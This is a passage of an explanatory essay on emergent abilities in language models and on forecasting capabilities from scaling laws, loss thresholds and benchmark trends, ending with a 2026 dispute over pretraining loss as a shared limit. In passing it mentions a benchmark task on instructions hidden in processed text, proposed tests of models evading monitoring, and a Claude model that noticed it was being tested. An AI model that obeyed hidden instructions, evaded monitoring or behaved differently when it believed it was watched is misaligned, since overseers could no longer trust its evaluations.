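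Koyejo's claim is plausible for arithmetic. Someone who knew that per-digit accuracy was rising steadily through 50%, 60% and 70% could extend the trend and multiply the per-digit accuracies to estimate when exact answers would become common. But the Stanford team chose edit distance after GPT-3 was known to be able to add. With dozens of measures available, at least one will often show smooth improvement in hindsight, and a forecaster needs to know beforehand which one it will be.

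For many tasks, no breakdown into simpler parts exists. Barak points out that people often don't know how to split up a complex task until they have solved it. A developer might therefore predict the next model's loss precisely without knowing which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the computation could not.

A smooth fall in loss can also be misleading. Wei and colleagues examined three multiple-choice tasks and found that, as models grew, the loss fell on both the right and wrong options. The two losses diverged only at the size where accuracy rose. Below that size, larger models were better at predicting the text of the options, but not at telling which option was correct.

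### Thresholds in the loss

The number of parameters may be the wrong variable to plot scores against. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but trained on about four times as much text, and it beat chance on MMLU. Du, Zeng and colleagues plotted scores against pretraining loss instead in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024).

They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested them at intervals during training on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. They then trained 28 smaller models from scratch on different amounts of text, and found largely the same relationship between loss and score.

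On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores rose. Two of the four were sets of exam questions, MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval. The other two were GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and its Chinese translation.

Du and colleagues therefore proposed a new definition, by which an ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. In symbols, with η for the threshold and L for the loss:

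score above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

Here f(L) grows as the loss falls. With a fixed amount of text, larger models have a lower loss, so a threshold in loss looks like a threshold in size. But a smaller model can also cross the loss threshold by training on more text. This helps explain how Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model beat the full GPT-3 on MMLU.

The threshold remained when the team replaced accuracy on the exam questions with smoother measures. The probability that a model gave to the correct option stayed near 25% until the loss fell to about 2.2. The team also used the Brier score, one of the measures that Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make jumps disappear. It adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better.

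The Brier score improved before the threshold, but that didn't mean the models had become better at picking the right answer. A model that puts 100% on one of four options at random scores 0 when it is right, a quarter of the time, and 2 when it is wrong, which averages 1.5. A model that gives each option 25% always scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25², or 0.75. Neither can tell which option is right, so a model can halve its Brier score merely by becoming less overconfident. In Du and colleagues' experiment, the score got no better than 0.75 until the loss passed the threshold. A drop in overconfidence could also have produced some of the smooth curves in the Stanford paper.

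This is the most direct answer to the claim that jumps come from the measure, but its four datasets cover only two kinds of test. The team used smoother measures only on the exam questions. Other developers can't use the figure of 2.2 directly, because losses on different texts aren't comparable.

A developer who knows the loss threshold for an ability can estimate how much more training it will take, because scaling laws predict the loss of a larger model. But someone has to train a model that crosses the threshold to find it, since the scores of models whose loss is still above it don't show where it is. In 2019, nobody had trained a model that could do most of these tasks.

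### Many small steps in a smooth curve

A model might learn each skill suddenly even though its average loss falls smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, showed mathematically how this could work. They assume that knowledge comes in discrete units, which they call quanta, and that a network either has a given unit or lacks it. Networks learn the most useful units first. How often each unit is useful follows a power law, so that the kth most common one helps with a fraction of predictions proportional to

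1 / k^(α+1)

A network that has learned the first n units then has a loss of about

L = a + C / n^α

where a is the lowest possible loss and C is a constant. If a network with twice as many parameters has room for twice as many units, the loss is a power law in size, just as Kaplan and colleagues had found. Every unit arrives in a single step, but there are so many of them, and most matter so rarely, that the steps merge into a smooth curve.

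The team built an artificial dataset to check that this can happen. Each of its 500 subtasks was to determine whether three particular digits in a string of zeros and ones included an odd or even number of ones. With α set to 0.4, the most common subtask made up about a third of the examples and the hundredth most common about one in 1,800. Networks learned individual subtasks abruptly, roughly from the most common to the rarest, while the average loss followed a power law.

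Michaud and colleagues found a less clear pattern in real text. They measured the loss on about 10 million tokens for a range of Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI released for this kind of study. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that predicting most tokens draws on several units at once. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any gradual curve can be explained as the sum of steps too small to see.

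A much larger study appeared in 2026. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, carried out more than 110 training runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters. They followed the loss on individual tokens, each in its own context. Typically the loss stayed on a plateau, dropped within a limited stretch of training and then levelled off again. They described each drop with an S-shaped curve:

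loss(t) = final loss + drop × [1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(t − τ)))]

Here t is the point in training, τ is the middle of the drop and λ is how abrupt it is. The drops had similar shapes but came at very different times, many early in training and progressively fewer later. Repeating one typical drop at all the measured times closely reproduced the rate at which the overall loss fell. This also worked when the researchers varied the amount of text or the size of the model instead of the point in training.

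In one experiment they used the measured learning times to train a model on more of the texts whose tokens it was about to learn, and its loss on new text fell 11% faster. The learning times are therefore more than a convenient way to describe a curve.

These results complicate the Stanford team's argument. Schaeffer and colleagues assumed, for illustration, that the loss per token falls as a power law. According to Wang and colleagues, this holds for the average over many tokens but not for individual ones. Still, an ability involves more than predicting one token. Addition, for example, covers a huge number of possible sums, and if a model learns them at different times, its overall score will rise gradually.

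### Variation between training runs

Most graphs in this dispute show a single training run for each model size. Training starts from random parameters and presents the text in random order, so two runs with the same design and data produce different models. A number called the seed fixes these random choices.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size.

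Seeing only the typical run at each model size can make a gradual trend look like a jump. Suppose 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of runs succeed at four increasing sizes. Most runs fail at the first two sizes and succeed at the last two, so someone who sees only those results will report a threshold in the middle, even though the chance of success rose by the same amount at every step.

Zhao and colleagues also measured the highest loss on any token in the answer, which changes continuously, and the models still fell into two groups, so strict scoring had not created the split. They did find one abrupt change, as no run was highly successful until the models had three layers, but the models had to be much larger before most runs succeeded. On this evidence, both sides were partly wrong, since each model either learned the method or didn't, but no single size separated the models that could learn it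 from those that couldn't.

Changes in the share of runs that succeed may also explain why scores on some tasks fall over several model sizes and then rise sharply. Wei considered such tasks especially good evidence of emergence because he doubted that another measure would smooth out the curves. In a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found a range of sizes over which the average score fell. The successful runs kept improving over that range, but fewer runs succeeded.

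Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so the team started with Qwen2.5, an existing family of language models. They randomly reset part of the final layers and retrained each model 80 times on news mixed with MMLU questions. When 10% of the text was MMLU, the versions with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups. One scored near zero because its models failed to give a valid option, and the other scored 25% or more. All the versions with 1.5 billion parameters scored about 25% or better. The ability in question was therefore largely answering in the right format, which is a simpler skill than passing exams.

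*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses existing Pythia models, which include models of the same size trained from ten different seeds. It tests models with 14 to 410 million parameters on simple tasks, such as continuing a sequence that had already appeared in the prompt. Some of the smallest models never learned to do this, but all ten models did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied a great deal even among models of the same size.

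In models that learned the task, the probability they gave to the right token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. This is a continuous measure of a single token, so neither strict scoring nor the product rule can have caused the jump.

The researchers also identified what had changed inside the network. A transformer has many attention heads, components that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. Around the time of the leap, several heads stopped spreading their attention almost evenly and began picking out the relevant tokens. When the researchers inserted the new attention patterns of up to 16 heads into the version of the model saved just before the leap, that version could largely do the task too. This is strong evidence that the model had learned something specific in a short time, although the tasks were very simple and GPT-3 is more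 than 400 times as large as the largest model they tested.

Even an abrupt change like this may have a gradual cause. Barak describes his own experiment, in which networks learned to tell whether certain digits contained an odd or even number of ones. Both the error rate and the loss dropped suddenly, but the parameters connected to the relevant digits had been growing steadily. A researcher who knew which parameters to watch could have seen the change coming, but in a large language model, usually nobody knows which ones to watch until after the ability has appeared.

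It is unclear how much luck matters in large models. Wang and colleagues found that a given token's loss fell at much the same time in three runs with different seeds, but Baherwani and colleagues found wide variation. The results might differ because Wang and colleagues used larger models, or because they looked at ordinary text instead of chosen skills. Larger models also succeeded more reliably in the other studies, so luck probably matters most for a model only just large enough to learn a skill.

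### What the evidence settles

The Stanford team argued convincingly that much of the apparent suddenness in GPT-3's arithmetic came from exact scoring and small tests. A jump in an all-or-nothing score is therefore no longer enough to show that a model changed suddenly. But their evidence doesn't support the claim that all such jumps are mirages. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic told Quanta Magazine in 2024 that some jumps remain under continuous measures, and the experiments on exam questions and repeated sequences support this.

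Wei and colleagues were right that flat scores in small models are a poor guide to how large models will score. There are too many examples for this to be an accident of one test. They acknowledged in 2022 that they hadn't shown that an ability always appears at a particular model size. Since then, researchers have found that the amount of training text and the random seed can both change that size.

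A jump that was not predicted may still have been predictable. The graphs show only that extending a line through earlier scores on the same task fails to predict it. Another method might work, such as one that uses the loss on the correct answers or the accuracy of each digit. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, however, still describes the unpredictability as inherent.

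In 2020, OpenAI could have scored GPT-3's addition by counting correct digits as well as exact answers. Brown and colleagues might then have seen the smaller versions improving and guessed that the larger ones would be able to add, but they would still have needed to think of testing addition before training the largest model.

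## Forecasts of ability made before training and how they turned out

OpenAI published no forecast of how GPT-3 would score on any test. By the time it trained GPT-4, the company was recording some predictions before seeing the results, and outsiders had begun to do the same for public tests. Several of these forecasts were wrong.

### GPT-4's loss and coding scores

GPT-4 was too expensive to train for much trial and error, so OpenAI wanted to use small training runs to predict the results of the large one. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two such forecasts, one of the loss and one of a coding score.

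The team made the loss forecast shortly after the final run began, without using any of its results. As test text they used OpenAI's own computer code, which was not in the training data. They fitted a curve to models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the amount of computation, b is a negative number and c is the part of the loss that no amount of computation removes. If b were −0.05, ten thousand times as much computation would shrink the first term by 37%. OpenAI reports that the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy.

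The coding forecast was more ambitious. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems, and the pass rate on a problem is the share of a model's attempts that work. For the problems in a group, the team found that roughly

−average of ln(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants. The logarithm makes progress visible long before a model solves most problems. A pass rate of 1% gives 4.6 on this scale, 10% gives 2.3 and 50% gives 0.7. Suppose that a model with a thousandth of GPT-4's computation passes 1% of the time on every problem, and that k is 0.25. Each tenfold increase in computation then divides the 4.6 by about 1.8, and the pass rate goes from 1% to 7.5%, 23% and finally 44%.

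OpenAI fitted this formula to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Its graph shows only the third-easiest group, for which the prediction was very close. OpenAI says its predictions for the other five groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

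The 15 problems that OpenAI left out are important because any ability that GPT-4 gained and the small models lacked altogether would have shown up among them. To estimate a pass rate of one in 100,000, a team has to generate hundreds of thousands of programs for a single problem. OpenAI therefore kept only problems that every model in the comparison could solve at least once in a large number of attempts, which means that even the small models already had a slight ability to solve them.

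The team also didn't forecast programming ability in general. GPT-4 solved 67% of the HumanEval problems, but only 3 of 45 hard problems from the practice site LeetCode, and its rating on the contest site Codeforces put it in the bottom 5%. It scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%. That result became famous, but OpenAI describes no forecast of it. OpenAI also published its forecasts together with the results, so readers can't verify when it made them or tell whether it recorded others that failed.

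At least one person outside OpenAI also tried to predict GPT-4's abilities, using the behaviour of smaller models and what was known about GPT-3. In *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4*, this forecaster supposes that OpenAI's predictions were more accurate because the company had all the information about both models. The main weakness of the forecaster's own method was that it ignored new techniques, such as letting the model take images as input.

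### A downward trend that reversed

A forecaster who extends a trend assumes it will continue in the same direction. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. Entrants tested their tasks on GPT-3 models, and the organisers then tested them on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind to check that the pattern wasn't limited to one model family. Of the 99 entries, 11 won $5,000 each, and none met the standard for the larger prizes.

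People find most of the winning tasks easy. In one, the model has to repeat a sentence that contains a spelling mistake, and larger models more often correct the mistake. In another, the prompt gives a familiar symbol a new meaning, such as letting π equal 462, and larger models are more likely to use the old meaning. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt.

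The winning task Hindsight Neglect asks whether someone was right to take a bet. A bet with an 80% chance of losing $50 and a 20% chance of winning $10 loses $38 on average, so taking it is a mistake even if the player gets lucky. In the prompt's worked examples, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses, so a model can get them all right by looking only at the outcome. In the final question, this shortcut gives the wrong answer. Larger models scored worse, apparently because they picked up the shortcut more readily.

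GPT-4 got nearly every question right, although extending that line would have predicted a very low score. OpenAI gives this as its example of an ability that remains hard to predict. There had been some warning in late 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues tested PaLM, which was trained with about five times as much computation as the largest models in the contest. Only four of the eleven winning tasks still showed a steady decline, and on six the scores fell and then rose again as the models grew. A likely reason is that these tasks contain an easier task that resembles the real one, and a medium-sized model can do only the easier task, while a very large one can do the real one.

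Scores can also improve with scale and then decline, as they did on one winning task, which tests whether a model ignores instructions hidden in the text it has to process. The organisers went looking for exceptions, so the contest doesn't show how common they are. But it does show that even the direction of change on a single task, normally the easiest thing to foresee, isn't guaranteed.

### What professional forecasters expected

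In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, published forecasts he had commissioned through the company Hypermind. The forecasters predicted the best score any model would reach by a given date on several tests, including two that Steinhardt had helped create, MATH (competition problems) and MMLU (exam questions).

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score by then |
|---|---|---|
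| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |

The best MATH score in August 2021 was 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to almost double within a year, but it rose sevenfold. They had predicted 52% for June 2025, a pace Steinhardt found surprisingly fast at the time. A model came within two points of that three years early. However, they overestimated progress on a test of how well image classifiers withstand deliberately altered pictures.

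Inside information from DeepMind would have helped forecasters predict MMLU scores. DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020, eight months before Steinhardt published the forecasts, but didn't announce it until December 2021. Gopher scored 60% on MMLU, already above the forecast. Chinchilla set the record in the table in March 2022.

The MATH result came from Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google trained further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Records are hard to predict because a single team can suddenly change them. Google announced Minerva at the very end of June 2022. Until then the best published score was 6.9%, so a week earlier the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic.

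Minerva also depended on methods that were not in general use when the forecasters made their predictions. It wrote out chains of thought, and it scored 50.3% by generating many solutions to each problem and taking the most common answer, compared with about 34% when it generated only one. So a forecaster who knew exactly how large Google's next model would be could still have predicted far too low a score because they didn't know how Google would use the model.

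### From loss to accuracy

Hypermind's forecasters used their judgment. Developers have since looked for ways to calculate a model's score before training it. The most common approach is to predict the model's loss and then estimate the score from that. A good example, in Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models (July 2024), concerns ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions.

1. Meta trained a series of small models and measured their loss on the correct answers. It fitted a straight line relating this loss to the logarithm of the training computation, and extended the line to the planned model.
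2. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating the loss to accuracy, and read off the accuracy at the predicted loss.

A common formula for such a curve is

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the score from guessing, a is the most a model can gain above that, L₀ is the loss at the middle of the rise and k determines how steep the rise is. If b is 25%, a is 70% and k is 10, a model whose loss is 0.3 above L₀ scores 28%, which is hard to tell from guessing. At L₀ it scores 60%, and at 0.3 below L₀ it scores 92%. In the middle of the curve, an error of 0.1 in the predicted loss changes the predicted score by about 16 points.

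The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, about 3,800 times as many as the largest of the small models. Meta reports that its forecast was only slightly too low but doesn't quantify the error.

This extrapolation is impressive, but the small models could not have supported it alone. For the second step Meta also used its older Llama 2 models, the largest of which took about 8 × 10²³ operations to train. Llama 3 took about 45 times as many. As with the loss thresholds that Du and colleagues measured, nobody can locate L₀ until someone has trained models that reach the rising part of the curve.

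Multiple-choice tests add another difficulty, which *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces to the probability that a model gives to the wrong options. If a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 30%, but raises that of one wrong answer from 15% to 35%, its loss on the right answer improves but it now gets the question wrong. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probability of each wrong option as well as that of the right one.

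### Using many public models at once

Few people outside the large companies can afford to train a series of models to make a forecast. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead used existing models, collecting the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on eight standard tests, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval.

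Families differ a great deal in how much ability they get from the same computation, so one can't simply plot all their scores against computation. Ruan and colleagues assumed that the families differ only in this efficiency, and that a few underlying capabilities S determine the scores on all tests. In simplified form, for a model in family f:

S = θ_f × log(C) + ν_f

log-odds of success on a task = β × S + α

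The constants θ and ν differ between families, while β and α depend on the task and are the same for every model. Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If each tenfold increase in computation adds 2 to the log-odds, a model's success rate rises from 5% to 28%, then 74%, then 95%. A steady rise in S therefore produces another S-shaped curve in the success rate.

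The researchers calculated S using principal component analysis, which identifies the few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. One combination, roughly an average of all eight tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Adding a second that emphasised mathematics and code and a third that emphasised programming brought the total to about 97%. Within each model family, the main combination rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of computation.

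They then hid the stronger models' scores and predicted them from those of the weaker models. Using models no stronger than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, they report accurately predicting performance on several tasks that others had called emergent, and how much chain-of-thought prompting would help. Using models weaker than GPT-3.5, they closely predicted how well GPT-4 would act as an agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps. The large number of models helps because one family usually has only three to five sizes.

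The GPT-4 result is less of a forecast than it sounds, because Ruan and colleagues predicted one ability of a finished model from its other abilities. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much computation GPT-4 used, so they had to estimate its S from its scores on simpler tests, which nobody could have known before it was trained. They also chose their method after all the scores were public. To their credit, they registered their fitted curves as predictions for models that didn't exist yet, and promised to report how accurate they were.

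Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) uses a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two models, and then uses that rating to predict its score on a test. In February 2025 the researchers forecast that by early 2026 agents would fix 54% of the software bugs in SWE-Bench Verified with ordinary tools and prompts, and 87% with the best available ones. In November 2025 Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, using fairly simple tools. The higher forecast was about six points above this result, but the one for ordinary tools was much too low.

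### Revealing an ability early by fine-tuning

These curves are of little help when every available model still scores at chance. In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues at Berkeley found that fine-tuning small models on a task could provide some information in such cases. The fine-tuned models rose above chance at a higher pretraining loss, and so with less pretraining, than models that only saw examples in a prompt. The more examples they used for fine-tuning, the earlier the rise began.

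In simplified form, their model of a score is

score = chance + s × max(0, η(D) − L)

where L is the pretraining loss, s is the steepness of the rise and η(D) is the loss at which the rise begins after fine-tuning on D examples. With invented numbers, suppose that η is 2.5 after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, 2.4 after 1,000 and 2.3 after 100. Extending the pattern to a prompt with ten examples gives 2.2. A developer whose best model has a loss of 2.35 would see nothing but guesses from a prompt, yet could estimate how much further the loss has to fall.

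Snell and colleagues tried this on four tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, with open models of up to 13 billion parameters. In some cases they could accurately predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would score above chance. That is useful to a company planning its next model, but the range is small compared with the gap between the two largest versions of GPT-3, which differ in training computation by a factor of more than thirteen.

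This is the method OpenAI could most plausibly have used in 2019. It had four sizes of GPT-2 and could have fine-tuned them on three-digit sums. But it would first have had to suspect that a text predictor might learn to add, and the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-3 might still have been too large for the method to work.

### Letting a network make the forecast

All the formulas so far assume that scores follow a curve of a particular shape. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to make the forecast without that assumption. They call it NeuNeu. It receives three things:

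- the model's accuracy on a task at several points so far in its training;
- the amount of computation between those points, and from the last one to the point it has to predict;
- the probability that the model gives to each of about 256,000 pieces of a test text, where other methods use only the average loss.

Hu and colleagues trained a predictor on 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each tested on 66 tasks. It predicts a range of likely scores rather than a single one. To test it, they gave it the first 20% of each new training run and had it predict the scores over the remaining 80%. The predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves fitted separately to each task.

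The comparison favored the curves, because the researchers gave them the true future loss, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. The curves' error was about four times as large on unfamiliar models, including larger ones and one with a different design, as on new runs of familiar models. NeuNeu's error grew less. Its ranges were also well calibrated, since those meant to contain the true score 80% of the time did so 77.6% of the time.

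The error is small partly because the scores fall within a narrow range. On MMLU, always guessing the average score from the training runs gives an error of 3.9 points, compared with 3.6 for the S-shaped curve and 2.0 for NeuNeu. The range is probably narrow because most models this small have barely begun to answer such questions. NeuNeu also uses data from the beginning of the run it predicts, whereas OpenAI and Meta had to forecast from other, much smaller models.

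The researchers also trained versions of the network with less information. On eight of ten standard tests, a version given no losses beat one given the average loss. The full version, which was given the separate probabilities, beat both on all ten. Past scores on a task were evidently a better guide to its future scores than the average loss was, and the loss helped only when the researchers kept the detail that averaging removes.

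### How often the curves fail

Papers on a forecasting method tend to feature the tasks on which it works. In 2025 Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho of New York University, who all later worked on NeuNeu, checked how often scores follow a predictable trend. They reexamined published results from a study of scaling laws and found that on 39% of the 46 tasks, accuracy rose along a simple curve as the loss fell.

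Performance on the other tasks declined, reversed direction or jumped suddenly, as Bowman had noted of tasks in BIG-Bench, or was too noisy to show any trend. Lourie and colleagues also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment, such as measuring the loss on a different text, could alter the trend and even change which of two sets of training data looked better.

The 39% figure depends on the tasks, on how strictly the fit is judged, and on the models, most of which were far smaller than GPT-4, so it is not a general success rate. Scores that show no trend among small models may begin to follow one once the models are good enough to do the task. Still, a developer cannot be sure beforehand whether a new task belongs to the minority whose scores follow a predictable trend. The successes of OpenAI and Meta are compatible with this, because OpenAI chose problems that small models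 could sometimes solve, and Meta chose a test on which its older models already did well.

### Forecasts need a test chosen in advance

At their best, these methods give developers two levels of foresight that they lacked in 2020. Developers can predict roughly how well a larger model will do on a given test, which is foresight of a specific ability. With Snell and colleagues' method, and to some extent Meta's, they can also predict the threshold at which scores will start to rise.

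But these methods can only forecast results on a test that someone has already chosen. A curve for HumanEval exists because OpenAI had decided that programming was worth measuring. Nobody could have used these methods to identify three-digit addition or French translation as abilities to look for, so people still have to foresee which kinds of ability might appear. The same is true of techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting. Ruan and colleagues could predict how much it would help stronger models because users had already discovered it.

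The forecasts also depend on developers continuing to use the same methods. GPT-4's loss was predictable from small models "trained using the same methodology". According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them far less. Better methods have contributed so much that computation alone is now a poor guide to a model's capability.

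### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed perplexity, or equivalently the loss, as a shared measure of general ability. Unlike a score, this measure doesn't require a test. He wants developers to agree on limits based partly on it, and not to pass a limit until they get better at understanding and monitoring their models.

His case rests on what OpenAI's models could do at each loss on the company's own code:

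| Loss | Model | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Productive use of chains of thought |
| About 0.76 | A recent model | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |

He points out that public tests go out of date. Those that developers used for GPT-3 were largely useless by the time of GPT-4. The loss has stayed useful for much longer, and it falls whether or not anyone has thought of the right test. This helps anyone worried about abilities nobody is looking for. But he filled in the table's last column after the fact, so the table records what happened at each loss and can't show that anyone could have used the loss to forecast it.

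Even the fall in loss has turned out to be hard to predict from one year to the next. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. From 2022 until early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and after February 2026 by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Someone who extended the earlier line in February would have expected a fall of less than 0.02 by November, and the later line gives about 0.12. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computation. A scaling law can predict the loss of a particular planned run, but it doesn't say what developers will be able to run, or with what methods, a year later. (According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the bend may be an artefact of the measurement, which thezvi doubts.)

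Kaplan replied for Anthropic in December. He mainly objected that the loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, as GPT-4o and o3 show. He found the same pattern in Anthropic's models. According to 机器之心, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores on Anthropic's index of general ability rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.5. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that the loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

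As thezvi observes, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have much the same loss in OpenAI's own figures, although they are almost three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress over that time must have come after pretraining. Someone who tracked only the loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models. thezvi also doubts that a lower loss directly caused the jump in mathematics, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time.

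On the other hand, the loss did track ability quite well among Anthropic's models from June to November 2026:

| Model | Loss | Index of general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

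Only the August model is out of order, but the size of the gains is less regular. A fall of 0.002 between the first two models came with a gain of 4.7 points, while a fall six times as large, from Fable 5.2 to the November model, came with a gain of 6.9. The loss may be good for ranking models that one company trains in similar ways, which is roughly what Kaplan means when he calls it an excellent research tool, but it may not predict how much better the next model will be.

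Anthropic's 0.225 can't be compared with the 0.732 of OpenAI's latest internal model, because each company uses its own test text. Microsoft, however, reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's code, split into tokens the same way, so that figure is comparable to OpenAI's.

Kaplan has two further objections, which are more about using the loss as a limit than as a forecast. A developer could make the loss look worse at almost no cost, for instance by changing the last stage of pretraining, because customers don't pay for a low loss. And a limit on pretraining alone might push companies towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. He points out that of four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less in automated tests. He admits this evidence is preliminary, partly because the best-behaved of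 the four was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested.

He would keep the loss as an early warning and add an index of general ability measured after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The index would have shown the gains of o1 and o3, but because it is made up of existing tests, it has the weakness Pachocki wanted to avoid and could miss an ability that none of them covers.

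Pachocki's own forecast, that further transformative abilities would appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, may soon be tested. OpenAI's internal model of November 2026 was at 0.732, and at the pace Cotra and Denain measured, the company would reach that range in roughly two and a half to four months. Because he named no ability, people may disagree about whether he was right even after they see what the models can do at that loss.

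## Abilities found only after training or release

Developers who forecast a model's score from a curve have to assume how people will use the model. If someone later finds a better prompt or gives the model a new tool, even an accurate forecast can be a poor guide to what the model can do. Developers also discover some abilities only because they or their users happen to try something. OpenAI learned of GPT-3's programming ability this way, from both its own staff and its users.

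### Programming in GPT-3

At a conference in February 2023, Dario Amodei said that while training GPT-3, OpenAI found abilities it had not anticipated, such as speaking Italian and programming in Python, according to The Washington Post's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*. After the release, the company learned from a user's tweet that GPT-3 could make websites in JavaScript. Amodei concluded that a company has to "deploy it to a million people" before it discovers some of what a model can do.

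Amodei didn't name the user, but it was probably the web developer Sharif Shameem. In a post of 13 July 2020, which *OpenAI’s GPT-3* reproduces, Shameem announced a program that turned a description of a page layout into JSX, an extension of JavaScript for building web pages. An MIT Technology Review article from that month, *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good*, gives one of his prompts, "a button that looks like a watermelon". It also quotes the programmer John Carmack, who described the discovery that GPT-3 could "sort of write code" as almost accidental.

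OpenAI knew that its models could write code before outsiders had access to GPT-3. In May 2020, its chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared at Microsoft's Build conference with a model that wrote programs from English instructions (VentureBeat 2020). WIRED later described it as a language model fine-tuned on code from GitHub. Datamation's *Microsoft Moves Toward AI That Creates Offspring* lists writing code among the "initially unexpected things" that Altman's model could do. This is better evidence of surprise than Amodei's recollection because it dates from the time. OpenAI learned fairly little from Shameem's post, since it already knew that its model could write Python and might well have guessed that it could write JavaScript.

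Italian is a weaker example. GPT-2 had already surprised OpenAI by learning some French from very little text, and the GPT-3 team deliberately kept other languages in the training data. They also planned to test translation from French, German and Romanian, so GPT-3's Italian can hardly have surprised them much.

Shameem posted while OpenAI was still admitting only selected applicants to a private trial, so the discovery did not take a million people. The variety of things people tried seems to have mattered more than the number of people, which suggests that a company could find some of these abilities by inviting a few hundred outsiders to try a model before release.

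### From simple programs to Codex

In August 2021 OpenAI offered outside developers access to Codex, the program-writing model already used in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, said in a video that programming had excited users more than anything else GPT-3 did, although "we didn't make that model to be good at coding at all". He said the company then knew that with some effort it could probably make something happen. Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Copilot AI Improved, Offered as API* (2021) concluded that Codex came about more or less by accident.

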